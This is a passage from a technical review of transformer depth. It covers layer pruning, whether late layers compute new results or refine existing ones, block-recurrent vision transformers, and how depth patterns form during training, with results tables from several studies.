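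Looping can't be the only problem, because fine-tuning on up to 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated the verbatim loops but did not restore the original accuracy. The gap between the pruned and unpruned models also widened with longer reasoning. Penalising repeated tokens reduced accuracy further. The researchers leave open whether much more retraining would repair the models.

Men and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate in long answers. Suppose removing a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99%. Accuracy on one-step questions would barely change, but the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake would fall from 90% to 37%. This would explain why models with layers removed still do well on knowledge tests but fail on problems that need long solutions.

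Answer length doesn't fully explain how pruning affects performance, however. HellaSwag requires no long answer, yet Llama 2 70B got worse at it as soon as layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues also had pruned versions of that model write out their reasoning on MMLU, and accuracy stayed flat over a wide range of pruning. They take this as evidence that the kind of task matters more than the number of tokens. But it is weak evidence about long reasoning, because even the unpruned model did worse when it wrote out its reasoning (about 43%, compared with 69% without). The written steps probably contributed little to its correct answers, so errors in them would not have lowered accuracy much.

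Reasoning therefore seems to need more layers than recalling facts, although these experiments don't separate the difficulty of each step from the number of steps. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar gap. With two layers removed, a Qwen and a LLaMA model kept about 85% to 90% of their performance, but removing more layers hurt performance on tasks with written answers much more than on classification.

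### The choice of criterion

Pruning methods usually rank layers as if each had a fixed importance. Kim, Yun and colleagues (*Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, 2026) tested this assumption by removing seven or nine layers from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They chose which layers to remove using either perplexity on web text or a margin on commonsense questions, which is roughly how much higher a probability the model assigns to the right answer than to the wrong ones.

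The removed layers formed a mostly unbroken run in the middle and later parts of the model when perplexity was the criterion, and were more scattered when the margin was used. Even with a fixed criterion, the set of removed layers depended on the search method. Kim and colleagues tried seven search methods with each criterion and compared the resulting sets by their Jaccard overlap, the number of layers in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, two sets of seven that share five layers have an overlap of 5/9, or 0.56. With perplexity, the average overlap between search methods was 0.63 for the Llama models and 0.36 for Qwen3-8B. With the margin, it was 0.51 across all three models.

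The next table shows the effect of removing seven layers with the simplest method, which tests deleting each layer alone and then removes the seven whose deletion did the least harm. Perplexity is an average over three text collections, and accuracy over six commonsense tests.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: perplexity | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
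| No layers removed | 10.3 | 75.9% | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Chosen by perplexity | 21.0 | 59.3% | 25.4 | 58.9% |
| Chosen by margin | 166 | 62.5% | 7,165 | 55.4% |

A perplexity of 7,165 means that Qwen3-8B could hardly predict ordinary text any more. It still answered 55% of the commonsense questions correctly, compared with about 38% for guessing. The two kinds of test rely on different parts of what the model does.

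But choosing layers by the margin did not reliably protect accuracy on commonsense questions, and in Qwen3-8B it did worse than choosing by perplexity. Changing the criterion strongly affected which layers were removed and how well the model predicted text afterwards, but across the study it moved average accuracy by at most 5.8 points. Changing the search method moved it by up to 7.5 points. Kim and colleagues changed the criterion and the calibration data together and used one random seed, so they can't tell how much the data alone contributed.

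### Concentrated or spread out

Several of the same researchers found differences between model families when they looked only at similarity. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, calculated the cosine similarity between the inputs of every pair of layers and averaged it over all pairs. From this average S they define a locality score:

locality = −log₂ S

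A high score means that distant layers differ a lot, so any similarity is mostly between neighbouring layers. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest score of the five models, 1.149, which corresponds to an average similarity of 0.45. OLMo 3 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B follow with 0.941 and 0.926. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B have the lowest scores, 0.685 and 0.644, which correspond to average similarities of 0.62 and 0.64.

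Their pruning method sorts the layers into groups with similar representations, removes one layer from each group and takes the rest from the groups with the most remaining similarity. When set to remove seven layers, it removed layers 10 and 22 to 27 from Llama 3.1 8B, but layers 3, 11, 20 and 29 to 32 from Qwen3-8B. Some of this difference comes from the method itself, because the researchers divided Llama's layers into two groups and Qwen's into four.

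Spreading the deletions out helped Qwen. Its perplexity rose from 13.7 to 27.9, whereas choosing layers by Block Influence raised it to 263. Its average accuracy on nine tests was also higher, at 56.7% compared with 51.5%. In Llama, the two methods gave almost the same accuracy (57.2% and 57.1%), although perplexity was again lower with the new method. Yun and colleagues did not test mathematical reasoning.

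### Vision transformers

*Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (Viespoli and Nanni, 2026) applied a score like Block Influence to image models. DINOv2-Giant kept 98.4% of its ImageNet accuracy without retraining after losing ten of its 40 layers. Removing one of ViT-Base's 12 layers lowered its accuracy by 7 percentage points, and removing four lowered it from 80.3% to 3.3%.

Training must also affect how many layers a model can lose, because depth alone doesn't explain the difference. DeiT-Base has the same architecture as ViT-Base but was trained on less data with stronger image augmentation, and it tolerated about twice as many deletions before its accuracy collapsed.

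An earlier study had found attention modules to be consistently the most dispensable in language models, but the vision models varied. The method removed attention modules first in DINOv2 and in SwinV2, an image model that processes its patches in stages, but it removed feedforward networks first in ViT-Base and DeiT. Deleting ten whole layers from DINOv2 did less harm than deleting only ten attention modules, which left 83.7% of its accuracy, or only ten feedforward networks, which left 89.5%. Perhaps the two modules in a layer depend on each other so closely that removing one does more damage than removing both.

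A second experiment shows how much the measured damage depends on the classifier that follows the remaining layers. Viespoli and Nanni trained a new linear classifier on the frozen output of each pruned model, for 12 datasets with subjects such as plankton, tree bark and medical images. With four layers removed, ViT-Base did not perform detectably differently from the full model across these datasets. The same deletion had ruined its ImageNet accuracy, so the output still contained enough information for the new tasks, but in a form that the old classifier couldn't use. The new tasks may also need less information, because these datasets have at most 44 classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000.

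Pruning made the 24-layer DINOv3 worse in the median over the datasets at every level tested, even with a new classifier. Its developers had trained it to imitate a much larger model, and Viespoli and Nanni suspect that this left little spare capacity. This is still a guess, because the study included only one such model.

### A property of the model or of the test?

Models differ in how much accuracy they lose when the same number of layers is removed. Men and colleagues used Block Influence to choose nine of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers to remove, and the model's HellaSwag accuracy fell from 71% to 53%. When Yun and colleagues used the same method to remove nine of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, accuracy fell from 79% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The two studies used different calibration texts, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap. The high pruning limits reported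 in 2024 may not apply to newer models.

Similarity between layers is also a fairly stable property of a model. Yun and colleagues varied the number of calibration texts from 32 to 512, changed their length and switched from web pages to Wikipedia. Their method chose the same seven layers every time, in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' findings, who changed the kind of damage they wanted to avoid, not just the sample of text.

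Whether a model can do without a layer depends on the task and on which other layers are missing. Two layers may carry the same information, so that the model can lose either one but not both. In Qwen3-8B, a method based on perplexity removed layers 2, 15 to 18, 20 and 21, of which Yun and colleagues removed only layer 20. The results were similar, with perplexities of 21 and 28 and accuracies of 54.9% and 56.7%. Qwen3-8B can apparently lose different sets of seven layers with similar effects on performance, so a list of its redundant layers would be misleading even for a single test.

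## Do later layers compute new things or refine old ones?

Deleting a layer tests whether a model needs it, but reveals little about what the layer does. A late layer could combine the results of earlier layers into something new, or adjust a prediction that those layers have mostly formed. A model's effective depth is the number of layers whose results later computation builds on. If an 80-layer model builds only on the results of its first 40 layers, its effective depth is about 40, even if the other 40 improve its predictions.

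Csordás and colleagues argue that current language models are close to this case. Most of their evidence comes from Llama 3.1 70B working on ten school math problems from GSM8K, but they also tested other Llama 3.1 models and Qwen 3.

### What each layer adds in Llama 3.1

Csordás and colleagues divided the length of each layer's addition to the residual stream by the length of the stream. This ratio stays fairly level through the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle, and rises again in the last few layers. The drop is largest for the attention modules. We should expect some decline, because the stream gets longer with depth. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but most developers use weight decay, which penalises large weights. Neither effect obviously explains why the drop is so sudden.

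They also measured the cosine similarity between each addition and the stream. If the stream is (4, 0), adding (1, 0) strengthens what is already there (cosine 1), adding (−1, 0) erases part of it (cosine −1), and adding (0, 1) writes something new (cosine 0). In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It abruptly turns positive around the middle, at about the depth where the additions become relatively small.

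Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a switch from erasing features to strengthening them, but an update with a positive cosine can also add new features. For example, adding (1, 1) to the same stream gives a cosine of 0.71, even though half of the added vector's squared length lies in a new direction.

### Current and future tokens

The skipping experiments test more directly whether layers depend on each other. The researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. They used the largest change across all tokens and prompts, since a model might perform a deep computation only occasionally.

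Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers' contributions a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the output probabilities about as strongly. The late layers therefore seem to make important contributions to the prediction that depend little on one another. However, this result is partly related to the first one. If a layer's addition is small compared with the stream, removing it barely changes the normalised input to later layers, so their outputs should barely change either.

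In another version of the experiment, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

The fragment "The dog chased the red" illustrates the difference between current and future tokens. At "red", a late layer might raise the score of "ball" above that of "car". The output matrix computes the prediction from the vector at "red", so this change affects the prediction immediately. If the text continues with "ball", the model receives that word as its next input, and the earlier odds of "ball" against "car" no longer matter. Predictions at later tokens may still depend on the fact that "red" describes the thing the dog chased, but earlier layers could already have written that into the residual stream.

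The architecture also limits what late layers can pass on. A later token can get information from "red" only through attention in a layer above the one that wrote it, so nothing the last layer writes can reach another token's computation. But this limit doesn't explain a drop around the middle, because in an 80-layer model, 35 layers could still read what layer 45 writes.

Results from the logit lens fit the same account. From around the middle of the model, the provisional predictions quickly approach the final one, and their five most likely tokens increasingly match the final five.

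The 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models show a similar but weaker pattern, and their late layers make relatively larger additions than Llama's. Qwen 3 32B is an exception. Unlike Llama's layers, its layers hardly build on each other's results from earlier tokens until about layer 40. A single layer then brings in most of the features from those tokens, and all the earlier computations become important. Its late layers still have little effect on future predictions.

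### Does a deeper model do more?

Csordás and colleagues compared 132 models on a public leaderboard and found that deeper models scored higher, even after accounting for the width of their vectors and feedforward networks. Depth therefore seems to help, but the extra layers could either perform new kinds of computation or divide the same work into smaller steps.

Linear maps between a 28-layer and a 48-layer Qwen 2.5 model suggest that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more layers, in smaller steps, because the best-matching layers were at the same relative depth throughout. If the deeper model had completed the shallower model's computation in its first 28 layers and then computed something new, its last 20 layers should have been hard to predict from the shallower model.

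But the maps could miss a small, important result. The researchers divided the length of the prediction error by the length of the vector they were predicting, so if that vector has length 100 and a new result accounts for a component of length 5, failing to predict it adds an error of only 5%. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, because training the 28 × 48 = 1,344 maps took 80 GPU-days.

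Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared more sizes of Qwen 2.5. They used three markers for the end of the effective layers:

- the layer at which the average cosine turns from negative to positive
- the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer at which the overlap between their five most likely tokens first exceeds 0.3

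The table gives each marker's relative depth on GSM8K.

| Model | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models have more effective layers but use about the same share of their depth. The numbers support this only roughly. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the cosine puts the boundary 13 layers earlier than the overlap does. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the KL marker is at 7% on GSM8K but at 75% and 89% on two other tests. The researchers acknowledge that the logit-lens markers are somewhat unstable. All three markers are also only indirect evidence of whether one layer builds on another, because they show when the prediction settles or when the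 additions change sign.

The same study compared base models with versions trained to write long reasoning before answering. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the cosine marker was at layer 46 in both versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, and the other two markers were two layers earlier in the reasoning version. Better reasoning therefore doesn't seem to come from using more layers per token. Writing out the steps gives a model another way to build on its results, because each token it writes becomes input to the first layer.

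### Do harder problems use more layers?

Because each step has to come in a later layer than the one it depends on, problems with more steps should use more layers if the model solves them step by step without writing anything down. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score:

depth score = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on how the model processes or predicts later tokens. If layer 10 has an effect of 3, layer 20 has an effect of 1 and the others have none, the score is (10 × 3 + 20 × 1) / 4 = 12.5. The test used 20 examples for each difficulty level of MATH, which contains mathematics problems, and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE, which contains questions that link as many as four facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

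They also replaced the residual stream at one token with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to find the layer after which the model's output no longer depended on that token. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers remained important until about the middle of the model. If the model had worked through the problem from left to right, the later numbers should have stayed important into deeper layers than the earlier ones.

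Hu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with everyday sentence completion, school mathematics and AIME problems. In Qwen2.5-32B, the cosine marker was at layer 43 for sentence completion and layer 46 for both kinds of mathematics problem. In the other models, the marker's layer did not rise consistently with difficulty.

These tests could miss some step-by-step computation. Most tokens in a long mathematical answer are fairly easy to predict, so an average over the whole answer could hide the few that need many layers. Replacing a number's vector shows when the model has finished reading from that position, but the calculation may continue in later layers. For example, the model could copy all the numbers to the last position at the same layer and then add them there one after another.

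### Two-hop questions

Studies of individual circuits have found intermediate results in successive layers. A simple test is a two-hop question such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" The model first has to identify France, called the bridge entity, and then recall its capital.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that when a model answers a two-step question, lower layers identify the bridge entity, which links the two steps, and upper layers use it to find the answer. For example, a model may need to identify a country as France before it can find the capital. If it identifies France too late, the remaining layers may not store the capital. To test this, the researchers copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the intervening layers processed it again. This often corrected a wrong answer. The result supports the order of the two steps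 and suggests that some upper layers lack knowledge that the lower layers have.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) proposes another reason for such failures. A model learns to produce "France" as an output when it learns that the Eiffel Tower is in France, but it learns to use "France" as an input when it learns that the capital of France is Paris. A vector suited to producing the word may not work for looking up another fact. The paper presents this as speculation, but it would explain how a model can know both facts and still fail to combine them.

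*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) studied a transformer trained on two-hop problems with the facts in the prompt. It found that the first layer links related names, the second finds the bridge entity, and the third uses that entity to find the answer. This method takes k + 1 layers for k hops. A method that needs fewer layers exists, but the model tended not to learn it.

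The order is less clear for longer questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions that the models answered correctly. It used Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into a placeholder in another prompt and lets the model continue the text. The continuation indicates what the vector represents. In Llama 3, the bridge entity of two-hop questions first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at layer 10.1. For four-hop questions, the final answer appeared earlier on average (layer 4.2) than the first bridge entity (layer 5.6).

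Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers retrieve many related facts at once and later attention modules select the answer. A simpler possibility is that the wording of some questions makes the answer easy to guess. For example, a question that asks for a continent has only a few possible answers, so a model could produce the right one before it has followed the chain of facts that leads to it. An answer that appears early therefore doesn't show that the model has already computed it, or that the later steps are unnecessary.

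A problem can also need less computation than its number of hops suggests. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), transformers that apply their layers repeatedly learned from problems with up to 40 hops and then did well on problems with 80. Replacing activations in a 60-hop problem showed that the answer depended mainly on the end of the chain, because the model had learned a shortcut based on the last few relations. A depth score that stays flat as the number of hops rises could therefore mean that the model can't use its layers for more steps, or that it doesn't need to.

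### Are the two sides measuring the same thing?

The circuit studies locate a particular intermediate result, while the depth score summarises effects across the whole model. Both findings can be right, because two successive steps could easily fit into the first half of an 80-layer model.

The depth score can also miss the last step of a computation. Suppose a model computes the answer "Paris" in a late layer at the last token of the question and outputs it as the next word. The depth score counts only effects on later tokens, and those tokens receive "Paris" as an input anyway, so the score barely reflects the new work done in the late layer.

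When Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated 3² − 2, Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens showed "nine" before "seven". Removing lens directions of this kind from a range of layers nearly eliminated two-step reasoning. Intermediate results can therefore matter in the middle and later layers of at least one large model, though Csordás and colleagues' claim that late layers mostly adjust the current prediction could still hold for most tokens.

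*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used family stories that break off just before the answer. In one, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to complete a final sentence about Elizabeth's relation to Michael with the word "daughter". The stories had chains of two to ten relations. Every answer was a single token, which avoided averaging over long answers.

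Among pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters, most of the smaller ones started to favour the right answer at the same layer for short and long chains. Four of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, did so several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. This is some evidence that these four models use more layers for harder problems, but it comes only from the logit lens.

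The researchers also changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", to change the model's answer. They then restored the original vector at one token and one layer and measured how far the original answer returned. If it returns, the answer depends on that token at that layer, so the test shows when the relevant information moves from the changed word to the last token. With longer chains, the models generally began moving information earlier and used more layers to do it. But longer chains also make longer texts, so some of the extra layers may process the additional tokens rather than additional reasoning steps.

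The effect was clearer after Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, especially when the training didn't have to preserve the models' general language ability. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, but fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B made little difference on most examples. The architecture therefore allows a model to use more layers for problems with more steps, but ordinary pretraining seems to encourage this only weakly.

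### Repeating blocks in a vision transformer

*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) proposes and tests the block-recurrent hypothesis that a trained vision transformer's layers form a few consecutive phases, and that each phase can be replaced by its own block, applied repeatedly with the same weights. The resulting copy must approximate the output of every layer in the original, not just the last. If the first phase covers layers 1 to 7, for example, applying the first block seven times and then the second block twice should give approximately the output of the original's layer 9. The copy has fewer weights than the original but performs as many steps, so it saves no computation.

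Jacobs and colleagues find the phases by calculating the cosine similarity between a token's vectors at every pair of layers. An algorithm then chooses the cuts that maximize the sum of the phases' average similarities. Suppose layers 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, as do layers 3 and 4, while all other pairs have 0.3. Cutting in the middle gives two phases with an average of 0.95 each, counting each layer's similarity of 1 with itself, for a total of 1.90. Cutting after layer 1 gives 1 + 0.67 = 1.67, so the algorithm chooses the middle. In the 12-layer DINOv2, it puts layers 1 to 7 in one phase and 8 to 12 in another. With three phases, it also separates layers 11 and 12 from layers 8 to 10.

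The researchers call the copy Raptor and train it in two stages. In the first, each block learns its own phase separately. Initially, the block learns to predict the next layer both from the original's true vectors and from its own previous prediction, which makes it cope with its accumulated errors. Predicting from the true vectors is easier but doesn't prepare the block to run alone, and the weight of this task falls to zero over the first five of 20 passes through the data. In the second stage, the researchers connect the blocks and train them together to match all 12 of the original's layers, working from the copy's own predictions.

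A three-block copy trained only on the true vectors reached 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Also training it on the block's own predictions raised this to 72.7%, and connecting the blocks brought one of the largest later gains. The table compares the finished copies with the original, using a linear classifier or a similarly simple output layer for each task. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and correct regions.

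| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Error in estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Three blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Four blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| Original DINOv2 | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

A copy with two blocks keeps 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and one with three keeps 98%. The copies lose more on tasks that need information about each part of the image. On segmentation, a copy with two blocks keeps only 83% of the original's score, and even one with four does worse than the smaller DINOv2.

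Jacobs and colleagues replaced one, two or three layers of DINOv2 with other layers from the same network. Accuracy stayed high when the replacements came from the same phase as the layers they replaced, but collapsed when they came from a different one. This is more direct evidence that layers within a phase are interchangeable than the similarity of their representations. However, layers in the same phase are also closer together, which could explain part of the difference. Replacing layers only with their immediate neighbours, and comparing replacements within a phase to those across a boundary, would separate the effects of phase and distance.

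### One block for the whole network

In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) went further and trained vision transformers that apply a single block at every step, rather than copying an existing model. In the ViT-Base size, one block applied 12 times reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for a standard model trained the same way, and used 8.6 million parameters instead of 86.6 million. In the 24-step ViT-Large size, the gap was 0.3 points.

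The narrower ViT-Small lost much more, falling from 78.2% to 68.1%. Increasing the number of steps from 12 to 18 hardly helped, but widening the vectors did, as did using several different blocks. At the original width, two blocks applied six times each reached 72.9%, four applied three times each reached 76.4%, and six applied twice each reached 78.1%, almost matching 12 separate blocks. A single block therefore seems to need enough width to hold the operations that separate layers would otherwise perform.

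The shared block does different work at different steps. In the ViT-Base version, around the middle steps, attention from the CLS token was best at locating the main object. It then became less precise while classification kept improving. Images generated to activate three of the neurons changed from simple textures at early steps to more structured patterns at later ones.

Byra and colleagues tested whether the steps use different parts of the weights by splitting each weight matrix into simple components, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. They estimated how important each component was at each step and removed the least important 60% from the matrix that produces attention values. Accuracy was about 54% when they chose the components separately for each step, but about 23% when they removed the same components at every step. Assigning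 the step-specific choices to the wrong steps also reduced accuracy. These results show that the same weights can perform different operations at different steps.

### What does a successful copy prove?

A successful copy proves that a network with fewer different weights can produce similar representations, but the original layers may still perform different operations. A wide block could apply different operations depending on the vectors it receives, as the single-block model appears to do.

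Raptor also uses a small network that takes the layer's number and produces scaling factors for the block's attention output, feedforward output and final output, so a block can behave differently at each step. This raised accuracy by 2.5 points during development. The match with the original is approximate, with a cosine similarity mostly above 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which leaves room for differences that matter in some tasks.

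In small-scale experiments, Jacobs and colleagues found that Raptor reproduced the representations of an untrained vision transformer better than those of a trained one, which further weakens the conclusion. An untrained network has not learned a compact procedure for recognising images, so the ease of copying must come partly from the architecture, which makes neighbouring layers similar even before training. The high classification accuracy of the DINOv2 copies is therefore more informative than a close match between representations, and the swap test is better evidence about the original layers.

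A recurrent model that copied the network perfectly could still compute new things in its later steps. For example, a program that keeps a running total repeats the same instruction at each step, but each total depends on the one before it. In DINOv2-Giant, Jacobs and colleagues found that the patch vectors settled fairly smoothly towards their final directions, while the CLS vector turned sharply near the end. The late layers may mostly refine the description of each patch, but they substantially change the summary of the whole image.

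## How do these depth patterns form during training?

Transformers learn some of their depth patterns, while others come partly from the architecture. Untrained models have no peak in estimated dimension, so that pattern must develop during training. But neighbouring layers resemble each other even before training. The position of the normalisation steps and the training method affect how similar the layers become and how much the late layers contribute.

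### The dimension peak

Valeriani and colleagues estimated the dimension of each layer at several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In the protein model ESM-2, with 650 million parameters, the early peak had formed by step 10,000, when the estimates for the other layers were still close to their values before training. Between steps 10,000 and 30,000, the estimate for the middle layers fell substantially, while the estimate for the last layers rose towards its value at the input. From then until step 500,000, the peak grew slightly and the estimate for the middle layers fell a little further, so most of the profile had formed in the first 6% of training.

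The largest iGPT image model followed the same order. Its curve was flat before training, and the first peak had appeared by step 130,000 of 1,000,000. The low point at 40% of the depth and the second peak in the last third of the layers developed later. Valeriani and colleagues link the later compression to the emergence of abstract information.

The language model Pythia-6.9B developed differently. Cheng and colleagues found that the estimated dimension of its representations grew in every layer over training, and that the peak across layers kept getting sharper until the final step, 143,000. They don't report a separate stage of compression in the middle layers. The two studies also reduced each input to one vector in different ways, so the difference in results may not be due to the type of data.

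Cheng and Antonello followed the same Pythia model through nine checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The peak moved between layers before settling at layer 13 of 32, which is also the layer that best predicts brain activity. During training, the best layer for predicting brain activity moved towards the input. They conclude that the model fits its first phase, "composition", in which it builds a description of the text, into fewer layers, which would leave more layers for predicting the next word.

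The architecture was the same at every checkpoint, so it can't explain the drift by itself. But the evidence for a shrinking phase is indirect, since it comes from the position of a peak in one model. Estimated dimension and brain prediction correlated at 0.94 across layers and checkpoints, but both increase with training, so we should expect a fairly high correlation even if neither depends on the other.

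### Features that change layers

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked individual features, which dimension estimates don't show. They trained a small supervised vision transformer, with 12 layers and vectors of 192 numbers, for 300 passes (epochs) through the ImageNet training images. For many combinations of layer and epoch, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 960 features on the CLS vectors.

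To find a feature again at another layer or epoch, they compared how strongly it responds to each of 50,000 test images. They did this in two ways:

- They applied the original autoencoder to the new vectors and calculated the rank correlation between the old and new responses. This works only if the feature's direction has stayed roughly the same.
- They trained a new autoencoder on the new vectors and looked for the feature with the most similar responses. This allows the direction to change, but it fails if the new autoencoder didn't learn the feature.

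The higher of the two correlations is the similarity score. At each epoch, the researchers calculated the feature's average layer, giving more weight to layers with higher scores and leaving out weak matches. If the average is 8 when the feature first appears and 5 when it last appears, the feature has moved three layers towards the input. They counted a shift of more than one layer as migration, unless the feature was spread over many layers.

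Most movement of features between layers happened early in training and went towards the input. At most about 4% of the features from any starting layer and epoch moved deeper. Where the movement was strongest, features moved about 2.5 layers towards the input on average. Features in the deep layers settled first. Many features in the early layers lasted a long time but kept shifting.

One possible explanation is that early layers gradually learn to produce features that at first only later layers could produce. But the method records the layer where a feature is easiest to detect, which may not be the layer that computes it.

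CKA would miss most of this movement. Järve and colleagues used it to compare layer 8 after the first epoch with all 12 layers over 120 epochs. It gave a single score for each combination of layer and epoch, and these scores showed a general trend. Individual features from the same starting point took quite different paths, so a stable score doesn't mean the features have stayed in place.

The features also became more specific. After the first epoch, 70 of the 825 features that the researchers classified (8%) responded mainly to one ImageNet class. By epoch 300, 461 of 1,406 (33%) did. However, these single-class features did not migrate noticeably more or less than others.

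The matching can link features that don't correspond closely. The best match for a feature that responds to terriers might be a feature for dogs in general, which would make a replacement look like a continuation. The cutoff for weak matches is half of the feature's own second-highest score, so even a feature with no good match gets a path through the layers. Järve and colleagues also used only one random seed, and they point out that patch vectors and self-supervised models might behave differently. Results on a second dataset with broader classes were similar overall, but there the features that migrated towards the input were mostly from later layers.

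### The position of normalisation

In most current language models, each module reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, an arrangement called pre-normalisation. The older alternative, post-normalisation, rescales the sum after each addition. If f is a module and norm is the rescaling step, the two updates are

pre-normalisation: h + f(norm(h))

post-normalisation: norm(h + f(h))

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where normalisation was applied. With pre-normalisation, the deep layers were very similar to each other, and removing almost any single layer after the first barely reduced accuracy on a set of science questions. With post-normalisation, the early layers were similar and removing one had little effect, while the deep layers were distinct and removing one reduced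 accuracy more. This is good evidence that the position of normalisation can cause weak late layers, at least in small models.

Sun and colleagues explain the effect by the growth of the residual stream. The rate at which a pre-normalised module's output, together with the stream it joins, changes with its input is

I + f′ · norm′

Here I is the identity, which passes a change on unaltered. The term f′ is the derivative of the module's output with respect to its normalised input, and norm′ is the derivative of that input with respect to the stream. Normalisation divides by σ, the standard deviation of the stream's entries, so norm′ is roughly proportional to 1/σ. As the stream grows, so does σ, and late modules respond less to what earlier ones have added. This fits the small effect that Csordás and colleagues saw when they skipped late layers of Llama 3.1 70B.

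The formal argument is less conclusive. Sun and colleagues prove that if the variance σ² grows exponentially with depth, the effect of the first layer's input on the output stays below a fixed limit, however many layers the model has. They infer that very deep layers must do almost nothing except pass on their input. But their result allows any growth rate between linear and exponential, and the limit applies only to the exponential case. They also assume that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, which is unlikely to hold after training.

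Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised copy in layer l by 1/√l, so a module in layer 16 receives a copy at a quarter of its usual strength. This limits what late modules add to the stream, so the variance grows more slowly. They found that it consistently improved next-token prediction in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens.

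In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested LayerNorm Scaling in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 200 and 400 billion tokens, and did not find the expected effect on depth. At both sizes, the model reached its best accuracy in earlier layers than an unmodified model. The larger one also had a lower depth score, meaning that the layers affecting later tokens were nearer the input. Slower growth in variance is therefore not enough to make late layers contribute more. The two studies may disagree partly because these models were trained for much longer.

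Researchers are also changing the residual stream itself. *LayerRoPE* (2026) widens the stream instead of limiting what each layer adds, and compares designs with up to 512 layers, each at its best learning rate. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers. Models with ordinary pre-normalisation stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every depth, but its developers ran the comparison, and a lower loss doesn't show how the model divides work between its layers. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) replaces pre-normalisation with a function whose output stays within fixed limits, and gives a proof that, under suitable settings, the variance is smaller than with LayerNorm Scaling. Given Kapl and colleagues' results, this proof is weak evidence that late layers will contribute more.

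### Growing a model during training

Kapl and colleagues had more success with models that start shallow and get deeper. One method, MIDAS, begins with four layers. After some training, it copies the block of four layers at or just before the middle, inserts the copy next to the original and continues training, so the two blocks can then develop differently. The researchers' variant, LIDAS, copies the four layers around the exact middle. The table compares 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters before any additional training on mathematics.

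| Training method | Prediction loss | Mathematical word problems | Artificial reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

On one of the reasoning tasks, the standard model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores. All these models had the same final architecture and training data, so the way a model is trained can make its late layers matter more, and pre-normalisation does not inevitably make them weak.

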